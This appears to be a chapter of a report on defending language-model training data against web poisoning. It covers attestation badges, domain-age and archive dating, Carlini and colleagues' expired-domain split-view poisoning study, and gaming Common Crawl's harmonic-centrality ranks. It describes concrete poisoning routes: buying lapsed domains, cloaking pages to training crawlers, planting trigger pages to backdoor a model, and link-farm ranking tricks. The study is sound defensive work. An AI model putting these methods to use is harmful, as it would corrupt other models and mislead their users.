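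Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a badge that a crawler could check for itself. The badge relies on the digital identity wallets that European Union member states must offer by the end of December 2026. A site's publisher uses the wallet to prove to an issuer that a real person is applying. The issuer then signs the site's domain name without seeing it (a blind signature). The site sends the badge in a response header, and software checks it against a public list of issuers' keys. A developer would have to run this check before text extraction, which discards the headers.

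According to Porcelli, the badge proves that some person vouched for the domain during a certain period, but not that this person wrote the pages or is honest. The issuer limits badges per pseudonym, but current wallets let one person create several pseudonyms at the same issuer, so a determined person can keep collecting badges until that changes.

### Why attestation works better for software packages

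The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, has supported attestations since 2024. Suppose a project keeps its code on GitHub and uses a workflow, an automated script that runs on GitHub's servers, to build each release. The process has four steps:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived token that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The workflow creates a temporary key. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that repository and workflow for ten minutes.
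3. The workflow signs the release's file name and hash, and enters the signature in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.
4. PyPI checks the signature and confirms that the project's owners authorised that workflow to publish. It then displays the attestation alongside the file.

Nobody has to guard a long-term signing key, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and trace the file to a particular repository. Web text lacks most of the conditions that make this possible.

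| Condition | Software package | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable bytes | Users install the same file that the workflow signed | Text extraction changes the article before training |
| A witness | GitHub runs the build and can report what it ran | Nobody observes an author writing |
| A gatekeeper | PyPI knows which workflow may publish each project | No registry records who may publish on a subject or under a byline |
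| A public record | Project owners can search the log for releases they did not make | Authors have no shared log to search for text published in their names |

Even under these conditions, an attestation does not make a package safe. In December 2024, attackers interfered with the build workflow of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. The first malicious releases had valid attestations because the authorised workflow had built them. The attestations still helped investigators work out where the malicious code had entered.

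A trusted author can also turn out to be the attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor, and the signatures on them were genuine.

### When an identity costs an attacker something

An attacker who can get new identities for free loses nothing when a developer blocks one. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Porcelli cites a result by John Douceur that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. Attestation can therefore deter poisoning only if identities are scarce and hard to replace, and someone can revoke them.

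The number of documents that each identity can sign matters just as much. If an attacker needs *n* documents in the corpus, can place *q* of them under each identity, and pays *c* per identity, the total cost is about

*c* × *n* / *q*

The schemes above differ widely on these terms.

| Identity | Cost of another one | Limit on its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-issued identifier | Nothing | None | Nobody, though others can ignore it |
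| Listed news publisher | A registered organisation that passes the IPTC's checks | None | The IPTC and the certificate authority |
| Human Authored mark | An identity check and $10 per title, or Guild membership | Ten titles per author each year | The Guild, through legal action |
| Personhood credential | The cooperation of another real person, or theft | Set by each service | The issuer, or a service that bans the pseudonym |
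| PyPI attestation | A free account with a code host | None | PyPI, by removing the project |

The Authors Guild limits each person to ten titles a year, with exceptions by special permission. If the same terms applied to web articles, an attacker would need 25 people and $2,500 in fees to place 250 articles in a year, but a single listed news publisher could sign all 250. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block honest publishers, since a newspaper that runs 100 stories a day would reach 250 on its third day.

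Scarce identities also attract buyers. Some participants in Idena, an early system that verified people through simultaneous online tests, rented their keys to others, according to Porcelli. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and hand the account to an AI system, wherever a service sets no limit on accounts per credential. They note that bots already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to detect them. They propose limiting accounts and making holders verify themselves again periodically. This makes renting more expensive but does not prevent it. A verified person can also still post misleading text.

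Revocation is less useful for training data than for most other purposes. The IPTC normally gives a publisher up to 30 days to correct a problem before it revokes the credential, though it can act at once in safety-critical cases. After revocation, a website can stop trusting the publisher, but a model already trained on the publisher's articles doesn't change. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger might also go unnoticed for months, and until someone found it, nobody would have a reason to revoke the credential.

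### The case against requiring attestation

A corpus that accepted only attested text would exclude people who have good reasons to hide their names. Adler and colleagues note that anonymity lets people in oppressive states speak without fear of retribution, but argue that a personhood credential reveals no name and that having several issuers would keep any one from gaining too much power. In another option, described in CAWG's draft, a human rights organisation verifies a witness's footage and removes the witness's identity before publishing it. This could also work for written testimony, although a developer would then depend on the organisation's judgement.

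Some risk remains in both cases. In Porcelli's design, a state that runs an issuer or obtains its records can learn which people hold proofs, though not what they read. The state can also block renewals by revoking a person's identity record.

Protecting anonymity also makes the credentials less useful for filtering a corpus. Suppose one person obtains badges for ten sites and fills all ten with poisoned pages. A crawler could confirm that each badge is valid, but the blind signatures would hide that the same person vouched for every site. A developer who discovered one poisoned site could not use its badge to find the other nine.

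Most old text will never be signed by its authors, many of whom are dead. The Authors Guild certifies books of any age, but a living author has to apply. An archive could sign its copies of old pages, which would protect their integrity from then on but wouldn't establish who wrote them. A developer could exempt text from before a certain date, but that would give attackers a reason to make new pages look old.

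Small publishers and less widely used languages would probably lose most. Under the IPTC's December 2024 credential policy, applications are not yet "open". The IPTC prioritises applicants partly by how easily it can verify their identity, which may favour its own members. It describes these limits as part of a phased introduction and expects them to change. It has also widened the choice of certificate authorities, which it credits with allowing Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ to join, but these are still large or national organisations. A volunteer-run news site in a minority language may have no registered company to verify.

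Cost is less of an obstacle for individuals in Europe, where the identity wallets will be free. People elsewhere would need another issuer. Adler and colleagues list equal access among the problems any such system must manage.

### Inferring the author from style

Unsigned text may still contain clues to its author. Stylometry infers authorship from writing style by comparing features such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length with samples from known writers. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tested it on blogs by 100,000 authors, and their software's first guess was correct about 20% of the time. In 2026, Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of their guesses were correct. Their method also used facts that people revealed about themselves, so this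 result does not reflect style alone.

Machine-written text makes the task harder, because an attacker can have a model write each page in a different style or imitate a particular author. Software can sometimes detect patterns typical of the model. Przystalski and colleagues reported in 2025 that their software distinguished Wikipedia text from text by GPT-4, released in 2023, with up to 98% accuracy. If a 2% error rate held across Ai2's 9.7 billion web pages, the software would misjudge about 194 million of them. Books by People rejected automated detection for its certificates because the tools are too easily fooled and make mistakes, its co-founder told Publishers Weekly (2025). If an attacker publishes under an invented name on a new site, there is no earlier writing under that name for stylometry to compare.

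## Dating a page, and the purchase of expired domains

When an attacker publishes under an invented name on a new site, the site's newness may be a warning sign. A developer could give recently registered domains less weight, or could trust text from before, say, 2018, when few people had a reason to poison a language model. Both rules need a date that an attacker cannot easily forge. A crawled page may come with several dates, which different parties control.

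| Evidence | Who sets the date | How an attacker could make a new text look old |
|---|---|---|
| Printed date, or a date field in the page's code | The site | Type an earlier date |
| Last-Modified header or sitemap date | The site | Change a setting |
| First capture in an archive | The archive | Corrupt the archive or its operator |
| Trusted timestamp | A timestamp authority | Corrupt the authority or steal its key |
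| Domain creation date | The registry for that domain ending | Buy an old domain |

### Dates that the site supplies

Google advises site owners to show a line such as "Posted Feb 4, 2019" on the page and to repeat the date in the datePublished field of the page's code. An owner can enter the same false date in both places. Google combines several factors to estimate when a page appeared, because any single one can be wrong.

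A printed date can also mislead on an honest site. Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a *New York Times* article in which the newspaper replaced one item in a list without noting the change. The article kept its original publication date, and only earlier captures revealed the edit.

Some sites also publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages for search engines and can give each one a modification date. Microsoft's Bing found correct dates in 79% of the sitemaps that had them and incorrect dates in 18%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* states that Google uses these dates only if they are consistently and verifiably accurate, for example when they match the last change to the page. A search engine can check this by visiting the page often, but a developer with a single capture cannot.

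The Last-Modified header is even less useful for dating text. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found the header in about 17% of responses in archives from 2019 and 2023. For 7.4 million pages from the 2023 archive, Thompson compared the header with the time of the crawl. The two times were identical in 53% of cases and within three seconds in 70%. Those servers had apparently generated the page when the crawler requested it, so the header gives only the date of the crawl. Of about 69 million responses in the 2023 sample, only 1.3 million (2%) had a Last-Modified date from an earlier year.

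Some of the older dates are wrong too. In the 2019 archive, about 365,000 responses had the same Last-Modified time, 04:29:37 on 24 April 2005. They made up nearly two-thirds of the headers dated 2005. Thompson suspected a fault in Common Crawl's collection process and corrected for it. A developer who used the header to find old text would have accepted all of these pages.

### Dates that an outsider records

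An archive dates each capture by its own clock. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) describes a page that an archive captured in March 2008, for which the server gave a Last-Modified date of December 2002. The archive can confirm the capture date but not the Last-Modified date, which it copied from the server.

A capture gives the latest date at which someone could have written the text, but not the earliest. If *w* is the date of writing and *c* is the date of the first capture that contains the text, then

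*w* ≤ *c*

The text could be a day or twenty years older than the capture. The crawler fetched the *Atmore Advance* article in July 2025. If no archive had an earlier copy, the captures alone could not establish how long before then it was written.

A trusted timestamp, like those in C2PA manifests, sets the same kind of limit. Someone in 2026 can have an old text timestamped but can't obtain a genuine 2010 timestamp, even by replacing an existing one.

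Usually, only a text's contents can provide evidence that it was written after a certain date. For example, a page that reports an election result must have been written after the election. An attacker who wants a new page to look old can leave out such details.

This asymmetry makes captures useful against backdating, but it also makes correctly dated pages look newer than they are if crawlers were slow to find them. A rule that required an early capture would exclude these pages along with everything published recently.

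### What an early capture rules out

Suppose a developer in 2026 is suspicious of an article on a domain that changed hands in 2022, and finds the same text in a capture from 2014. Neither the new owner nor any of today's language models wrote the article. Its author could not have been reacting to anything that happened after 2014, such as the launch of a product that the article seems to promote, but could still have meant to deceive readers.

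These conclusions depend on comparing the text in the two captures. Common Crawl's digests make this easy if the page's bytes have not changed. Otherwise, the developer has to extract the article from both captures and compare the words.

Training only on old archives is a simpler protection. Nobody can now add a page to Common Crawl's archive from December 2013, provided that Common Crawl keeps its files intact, so pages planted later could not affect a model trained only on archives from that period. However, the training data would contain nothing about the years since, and most developers want recent text.

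Researchers have also combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a page's creation date, which is "almost always unavailable" according to *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012). In *Carbon Dating The Web*, SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013) built a tool that used the first archive capture, the first tweet and the first shortened link to a page, the Last-Modified header, and the date of Google's last crawl. They tested it on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they had checked by hand, with nobody trying to mislead the tool. It produced an estimate for 76% of the pages, and the correct date for 33%.

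### Whether the archive can be trusted

A capture date is only as reliable as the archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of archive.today, a popular archiving site unconnected to the Internet Archive, had altered some of its stored pages. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that the operator had replaced one of their own aliases with a blogger's name. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, the evidence suggests that the operator wanted to discredit the blogger. Two days after the discovery, English Wikipedia decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to the site.

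An outsider may be able to mislead readers without altering an archive's files. UW Security Lab's *Rewriting History* (2017) describes an attack that made a 2011 snapshot in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine temporarily display content from 2017. DSHR's Blog (2017) explains that this attack and three related ones changed what a reader's browser displayed, not the archive itself. A corpus builder who reads the stored responses directly should therefore be less exposed than someone viewing the page in a browser.

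*The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025) shows that attackers can distinguish archives' crawlers from other visitors and influence how their own sites are archived. An attacker could serve a harmless page to an archive and the poisoned version only to the crawler that supplies training data. A developer would have to compare the two versions to notice the difference. Matching captures in two independent archives are therefore better evidence than a capture in one.

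### Domain age as a reputation signal

A domain's age comes from its registration record. The registry for an ending such as .com records when each name was created, and anyone can look up that date through a public service called WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. The site's owner cannot change the date, but it applies only to the name and doesn't show when the pages were written.

Spam and fraud filters distrust new domains because criminals use domains up quickly. Once a security company adds a phishing site to a blocklist, browsers and email providers block it, so the criminals abandon the name and register another. Interisle (2026), a consulting group, examined the 85 million names registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .org. By May 2026, 8.5 million (10%) were on blocklists, and about 98% of those appeared to be malicious from the start. Interisle estimates the true share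 at about 20%, after allowing for later listings and related domains that the blocklists had missed. WhoisXML API, a company that analyses registrations, puts it at about a quarter, according to Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026).

A domain's ending matters as well as its age. Interisle found that 4.9% of new .com names, 34.6% of new .top names and 72.9% of new .locker names were malicious registrations.

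Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, measured the age of malicious domains at detection. They collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. At least five scanners had flagged each domain. They separated domains that attackers had registered from legitimate sites that attackers had broken into, and the ages below are for the attacker-registered domains.

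| Age at first detection | Share of attacker-registered domains |
|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 7.4% |
| Within 7 days | 29.9% |
| Within 60 days | 50% |
| Within 403 days | 90% |

On these figures, a filter that rejected domains under 60 days old would have stopped half of them at the time of detection, and a limit of 13 months would have stopped about 90%. However, Mashood and Nabeel had no direct evidence of who controlled each domain. They assumed that every domain at least three years old was a legitimate site that attackers had broken into, and left it out of the calculation. This excluded about 159,000 domains, roughly 12% of those with a known creation date. Attackers may have bought some of these old domains, so the study cannot show how often they do this. About a tenth of all the domains also had no usable creation date.

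Interisle reports that some criminals already leave domains unused for months to get around scoring systems that penalize new ones. Between June and December 2025, blocklists added 2.32 million domains that had been registered in 2024, at least five months earlier.

Waiting for a domain to age would probably be easier for someone who wants to poison training data than for a phisher, who needs a steady supply of fresh domains because each one soon stops working. A poisoner needs a crawler to collect the pages only once, and can register 50 domains, put harmless articles on them and wait a year before using the domains. They would pay only the registration and renewal fees.

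Ageing does not hide that someone registered many names together. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of attacker-registered domains shared a registrar (the company that sold the name) and a creation date with at least four others. The largest group had 2,168 domains. But large registrars sell thousands of names a day, so unrelated buyers could easily end up in the same group. A shared registrar and date are stronger evidence of a single buyer when the names also look alike, as with 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top.

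Distrusting new domains would also affect many honest sites. Even on Interisle's higher estimate, four out of five new domains are not malicious. The blocklists record phishing, malware and scams, but nobody seems to have measured what share of new domains contain text meant to influence a model.

### Buying part of a dataset

An attacker can buy an old domain instead of waiting for a new one to age. Domain owners pay for a fixed period, and if they stop renewing, someone else can register the name. In 2022, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether they could use this to take over parts of existing training datasets. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), covers ten image datasets, seven of them with captions, and also describes a separate attack on Wikipedia.

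The maintainers of these collections published lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each image, rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloaded the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, for instance, lists about five billion image addresses with captions. If a domain on the list lapsed, its buyer could put any image at the listed address, and later users would download that image instead of the one the maintainer had seen. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

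To find expired domains, they used two data centres to look up every domain on the lists in May 2022 and again that August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded names that already belonged to resellers, then ranked the buyable domains by how many images each provided per dollar. The shares that $1,000 could buy and the monthly downloads in this table are minimum estimates.

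| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

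Older lists generally had more expired domains, but a new list was not safe either. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of its images. Its maintainers had taken almost a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

The study's best-known figure is $60, which was enough at July 2023 prices to control 0.01% of LAION-400M for a year. That share is about 41,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each.

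### Who was still downloading

The purchase would have been pointless if everyone who wanted these datasets already had a copy. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three at random, and began logging requests to them in August 2022. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers and other visitors. They counted a download only if all of the following applied to a single internet address:

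- it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains;
- it requested at least one image from each of the six domains;
- at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset.

They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. An attacker with the same domains could have sent poisoned images to everyone who downloaded the data. The researchers returned a "not found" error instead.

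They tested the effect on a model separately, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) on domains that could be bought, and left the captions unchanged. In one test, the attack made the trained model mislabel a chosen image for 60% of the targets. In another, it made a safety filter treat a harmless image as explicit for 90% of them.

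They also searched for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they looked for domains with a new owner and altered images. They found one, but its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

### What dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed a check. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image alongside its address. The user hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the result differs from the published hash. A buyer of the domain cannot feasibly make a different image with the same hash.

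Six datasets had added these hashes by 2024: CC-3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, already had hashes before the study, but most download programs did not check them.

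One reason is that the check rejects many harmless changes. Sites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who applied the check would have lost 62% of the images still available. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

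The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection. Both points seem fair, since the remedy was familiar but few people used it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, still lists the purchase of expired domains as a risk to large, distributed datasets.

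### Text that was hostile when first indexed

The hash protects against changes made after the maintainer computed it. Suppose a maintainer indexes a page in March, an attacker buys the domain and changes the page in June, and a user downloads it in September. The hashes differ, and the user discards the page. But if the attacker bought the domain in January and changed the page before March, the maintainer computed the hash from the poisoned version, so the user's copy passes the check.

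The same happens if an attacker registered the domain and wrote the page from the start. The maintainer would need some other way to judge the page at the time of indexing. Carlini and colleagues could not compare LAION-400M with its original files because nobody had saved them. Hashes added to such a list later can only describe what the sites were serving by then, so they leave a larger gap than hashes recorded at indexing.

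Most open text corpora have little need for this defence, because their builders distribute the text itself. Everyone who downloads FineWeb gets the text that Hugging Face extracted from Common Crawl, even if the original domain has since changed owners. A developer would be exposed to split-view poisoning only if they fetched the pages again from the URLs in the corpus.

Text is at risk earlier, when the crawler visits. Each new Common Crawl archive contains whatever sites are serving at the time, including pages from sites with new owners. Carlini and colleagues note that there is no trusted original of the web to check a crawl against. They suggest accepting material only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them. But this would also remove original reporting that appears on only one site.

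An attacker targeting text data might not need many domains. The backdoor described earlier, which made models produce gibberish, took 250 documents, and a single lapsed site could easily have that many pages. The attacker would still need the crawler to visit those pages and the filters to keep them.

### An old domain with a new owner

Whether an age score detects the purchase depends on how the buyer got the name and how the developer measures age. If the registry deletes a lapsed name, the next buyer gets a new creation date. Most of the domains that Carlini and colleagues could buy had probably been deleted, so a score based on creation dates would have treated them as new. But expired names often go to auction before the registry deletes them, and owners also sell names directly. In both cases the name keeps its original creation date, so the site looks as old as it did before the sale.

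A score based on the first capture in Common Crawl or the Wayback Machine fails in all of these cases, because the old captures remain under the same domain name. The buyer also inherits links from other sites to the previous owner's pages.

A developer could look for the change of owner itself, using several kinds of data.

| Evidence of a new owner | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|
| A creation date later than the first archive capture | Misses auctions and direct sales |
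| A different registrar or different name servers | Also occurs when the same owner changes provider |
| A different registrant, the person or company that holds the name | Registrars often hide this information |
| A sharp change of content between captures | Also occurs after an honest redesign; misses a buyer who restores the old pages |

The first of these checks is the easiest because it needs only the current registration record and an index of old crawls. The next two require records from before the sale. An ordinary lookup gives only the current registrar and name servers, so a corpus builder must have saved earlier results or buy them from a company that did. ICANN, the body that oversees generic endings, requires their registries and registrars to provide basic registration data through RDAP. Interisle reports that similar data for country endings, such as .de and .uk, are only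 partly available and often missing altogether.

Content changes alone would produce far too many alarms. By April 2022, about five months after LAION-400M's release, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains (73%) had at least one altered image, by the researchers' measure, and the researchers found no sign of an attack among them. In CC-3M, they therefore also checked registration records for when each domain was last purchased. This left few candidates, but two were false alarms because their owners had let the records lapse and then renewed them, and had also recompressed their images.

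A developer who finds a transfer could reasonably restart the site's reputation from that date. Captures from before the transfer could keep their trust weight, and later captures would start with the weight of a new site. This would also penalise honest buyers, such as a company that takes over a local newspaper and continues to publish it.

### How search engines treat expired domains

Search engines have had this problem for longer, because an old domain can help a page rank well. Google announced a spam policy against "expired domain abuse" in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The policy covers buying an expired domain and reusing it "primarily to manipulate search rankings" with content of little or no value to users, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024) quotes it. One of Google's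 reasons is that visitors may think the new content belongs to the older site, according to TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024). Google added the category to its public spam report form in May 2024.

The policy permits people to buy and reuse old domains for other purposes, so it depends on Google's judgement of what the buyer intends and whether the content is useful. A poisoner might not look like a spammer on either point. The buyer of a lapsed gardening site could restore its old articles from an archive, keep publishing reasonable advice, and add 250 pages that each contain a trigger phrase. These pages would not need to rank in search or attract human readers.

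Google does not appear to publish a list of the domains it has penalised, so a corpus builder cannot reuse its decisions. Common Crawl's archives contain the new owner's page under the old domain name, with no note that the ownership has changed.

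## Ranking sites by their links in Common Crawl

Common Crawl publishes ranks for the sites in its link data, whereas search engines keep most of their judgements about individual sites private. The ranks depend only on links, so a site ranks high if many others link to it, directly or through intermediate sites. Common Crawl also uses the ranks to decide which pages to fetch, so a form of source reputation affects what language models learn before any developer decides how much weight to give each source based on trust.

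Common Crawl released its first in-house map of links in May 2017, partly to produce a ranked list of hosts for expanding the crawl (Common Crawl, 2017). The map had 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links between them. The crawler had visited only 17% of the hosts, and the rest, about 320 million, were found through links on other sites. Common Crawl now publishes new maps every month, for hosts and for whole domains. Burns (2026), a Common Crawl employee, reports in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that each release covers between 94 and 163 million domains.

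### How the crawler uses the ranks

In reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described how the crawler chooses pages:

1. Common Crawl maintains a large database of URLs. New ones come from the previous crawl, a small side crawl and sitemaps, with some randomness in the selection. Each host and domain has a limit on its number of URLs, which depends on its rank by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily other sites lead to it.
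2. Before each crawl, software gives every URL a score. It starts with a score for the page, adds a little for each day since the last fetch, and adds more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts points for dead pages and for URLs that the crawler has not come across recently.
3. The software discards URLs below a threshold and sorts the rest by score. It then takes URLs from each host and domain until it reaches a second limit.

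A higher rank therefore lets a site have more pages in the database from which Common Crawl draws each crawl. Nagel gave no figures for the limits, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

Burns argues that central sites also gain because the crawler visits them more often, so they appear in more monthly archives and are better represented in training data. Deduplication weakens this effect, because it would normally reduce ten captures of an unchanged page to one copy. A central site probably benefits more from having many different pages in the crawl.

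The limits could hinder an attacker who puts 250 poisoned pages on one obscure site, because the crawler might fetch only some of them. The attacker could spread the pages over several sites or try to improve the site's rank.

The limits affect honest sites too. A Mozilla report found that low-scoring domains, including those of "digitally marginalized communities", are less likely to be in the crawl, according to *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, a newsletter article by the search consultant Metehan Yesilyurt.

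### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the harmonic centrality of a site *v* as

H(*v*) = Σ 1 / d(*u*, *v*), summed over every other site *u*

Here d(*u*, *v*) is the smallest number of links a visitor must follow to get from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* contributes 1 point, a site two links away contributes 1/2, and a site three links away contributes 1/3. A site with no route to *v* contributes nothing.

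Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* prints the distance in the other direction, as d(*v*, *u*), but refers readers to Boldi and Vigna for details. The direction matters because, if outgoing links counted, anyone could get a high score by linking to Wikipedia and a few other large sites.

Boldi and Vigna tested harmonic centrality and older measures against three axioms, which are properties that a sensible measure of importance should have. One is that a new link to a site should always raise that site's score. Only harmonic centrality satisfied all three. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) gives the exact condition for the link axiom in a family of scores that award a fixed number of points for each distance. The points must never be negative or increase with distance, and a direct link must earn more than a route of two links. Harmonic centrality meets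 this condition because it awards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The axiom is reasonable for measuring importance, but it also means that every new link an attacker obtains to a site will raise that site's score.

PageRank, which Google's founders introduced in the 1990s, treats a link as a share of the linking page's own score. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of page *p* as

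r(*p*) = α × Σ r(*q*) / ω(*q*) + (1 − α) / *N*

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small minimum score, even if no page links to it. The same formula works for whole sites.

In PageRank, a page with 500 outgoing links passes each target 1/500 of what it would pass to a single one. Harmonic centrality doesn't divide a page's influence among its links, so a link from a directory counts the same whether the directory lists one site or a million.

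### What a single link is worth

Suppose 1,000 hosts link directly to a well-connected site (a hub), and another 10,000 can reach it in two steps. Someone then creates a new site and gets one link from the hub. Every route to the new site goes through the hub, so each of those hosts is one step farther from the new site than from the hub.

| Hosts | Points for the hub | Points for the new site |
|---|---|---|
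| The hub itself | None | 1 |
| 1,000 hosts that link to the hub | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000 × 1/2 = 500 |
| 10,000 hosts two steps from the hub | 10,000 × 1/2 = 5,000 | 10,000 × 1/3 ≈ 3,333 |
| Total | 6,000 | About 3,834 |

One link gives the new site about 64% of the hub's score. The extra step changes a host's contribution from 1/*d* to 1/(*d* + 1), which is at least half as much. A link from any hub therefore gives a site more than half of the hub's score. The share is higher when most hosts are further away, and would be about 80% if they were four steps from the hub.

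By comparison, if the hub links to 500 sites, PageRank gives the new site 0.17% of the hub's score (0.85/500), plus the minimum that every site gets.

If the new site also links to 1,000 more sites with the same owner, each of them gets about 2,835 points, or 47% of the hub's score. With PageRank, those 1,000 sites would share what the new site received.

A good score therefore costs about as much as one link from a well-connected site. That link may be free if the site lets visitors post links, and someone who buys a lapsed domain can acquire the old links to it. Common Crawl also counts links to images, script libraries and fonts, so a site might raise its score by offering an image or script that other sites embed.

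A good rank can be harder to get than a good score, because rank depends on how other sites score. A real hub might link to a million sites, and all of them would get the same benefit. Common Crawl sets its URL limits by rank, so a site with 64% of a hub's score does not necessarily get 64% of the hub's URL allowance.

### How search marketers use the scores

Search marketers, who help sites appear prominently in search results, have started to use Common Crawl's ranks to make their clients more visible to language models. Burns describes a free tool from Yesilyurt that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains over five periods from 2023 to 2025 and lets users compare up to ten at once.

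Marketers use such data to compare a client with its competitors, to see whether new links have improved the client's crawl priority, and to choose which sites to seek links from. Burns advises them to consider a linking site's position as well as the number of links, and suggests that one link from the web's core could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. The calculation above supports this advice. Burns expects harmonic centrality to become a standard feature of marketing software.

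In March 2026, Common Crawl added its own lookup tool, which plots both scores over time for the top 1,000 domains (*Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*, Common Crawl, 2026). Anyone can download the ranks of the remaining domains. Public ranks help researchers, but they also let an attacker check each month whether a purchased link has raised a site's rank. This would be harder with a search engine's private scores.

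It is less certain that a better rank makes a language model mention a site more often. Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia have the highest ranks and are among the sites that models cite most. But models could cite them because of their real authority or their performance in live searches, as well as their presence in training data. The citation figures in the account are also based on Google rankings, not harmonic centrality. An AI system has a 46–48% chance of citing a site in first place on Google, compared with about 20% for a site in tenth place.

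### Link farms and sites created in bulk

A link farm is a group of sites or pages created to link to one another or to a chosen target. Gyöngyi and colleagues cite host names such as buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com, thousands of which could lead to the same machine.

PageRank is vulnerable to link farms because every page has a minimum score to pass on. If an attacker creates 100 pages that link only to a target, and α is 0.85, the target's PageRank becomes 86 times that of a page with no incoming links. If the target also links back to all 100, part of its score loops back to it, and the figure rises to about 310. *MeritRank* (2022), a study of reputation systems for online networks, identifies such loops as the most effective way to attack PageRank.

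The same 100 sites would add at most 100 points to the target's harmonic centrality. If 50 million sites can reach a well-connected site in four steps, they give it 12.5 million points, so an attacker would need about 12.5 million farm sites to match it. Common Crawl states that harmonic centrality is harder to game than PageRank. This is true for an isolated farm but not for an attacker who has a link from a hub, as the earlier example shows.

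The crawler also has to visit a farm before the farm's links count. A host that appears in Common Crawl only through other sites' links has no recorded outgoing links, so it adds nothing to other sites' scores. A new farm has no rank to attract the crawler, but submitting a sitemap or posting a few links elsewhere may be enough to get it crawled.

A link farm costs more to build when the ranking covers domains instead of hosts. The owner of one domain can create thousands of host names under it for free, and the host-level ranking counts each crawled host separately. The domain-level ranking counts them all as one domain, so the attacker has to pay to register more domains.

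### Why links alone cannot expose fake sites

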